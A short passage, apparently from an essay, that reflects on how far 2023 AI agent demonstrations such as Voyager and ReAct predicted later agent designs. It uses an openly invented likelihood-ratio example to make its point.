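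If striking demonstrations came before 80% of the abilities that spread and 60% of those that didn't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.33. Someone who had thought an ability 50% likely to spread should then raise that to 57% after seeing a striking demonstration of it. These percentages are invented, because nobody has compiled the list of 2023 demonstrations needed to calculate real ones. A fair list would have to record what each demonstration seemed to predict before anyone checked how it turned out.

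Voyager's experiment was a poor guide to which agent designs would last. ReAct never made a wooden tool in it, but agents in 2026 work more like ReAct, with its simple cycle of reasoning, acting and reading the result, than like Voyager, with its separate curriculum, critic and skill library. ReAct failed in Minecraft more because the model was too weak than because it lacked those extra components.

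Voyager may also have added little to what people already knew. Programmers in 2023 knew that GPT-4 could write code and often fix it when shown an error. Anyone who expected those abilities to improve had good reason to expect coding agents, even without Voyager's results in Minecraft. Voyager did show that the same abilities could keep an agent busy for 160 rounds without a person choosing each task, but this is the part that has carried over least to work outside games.
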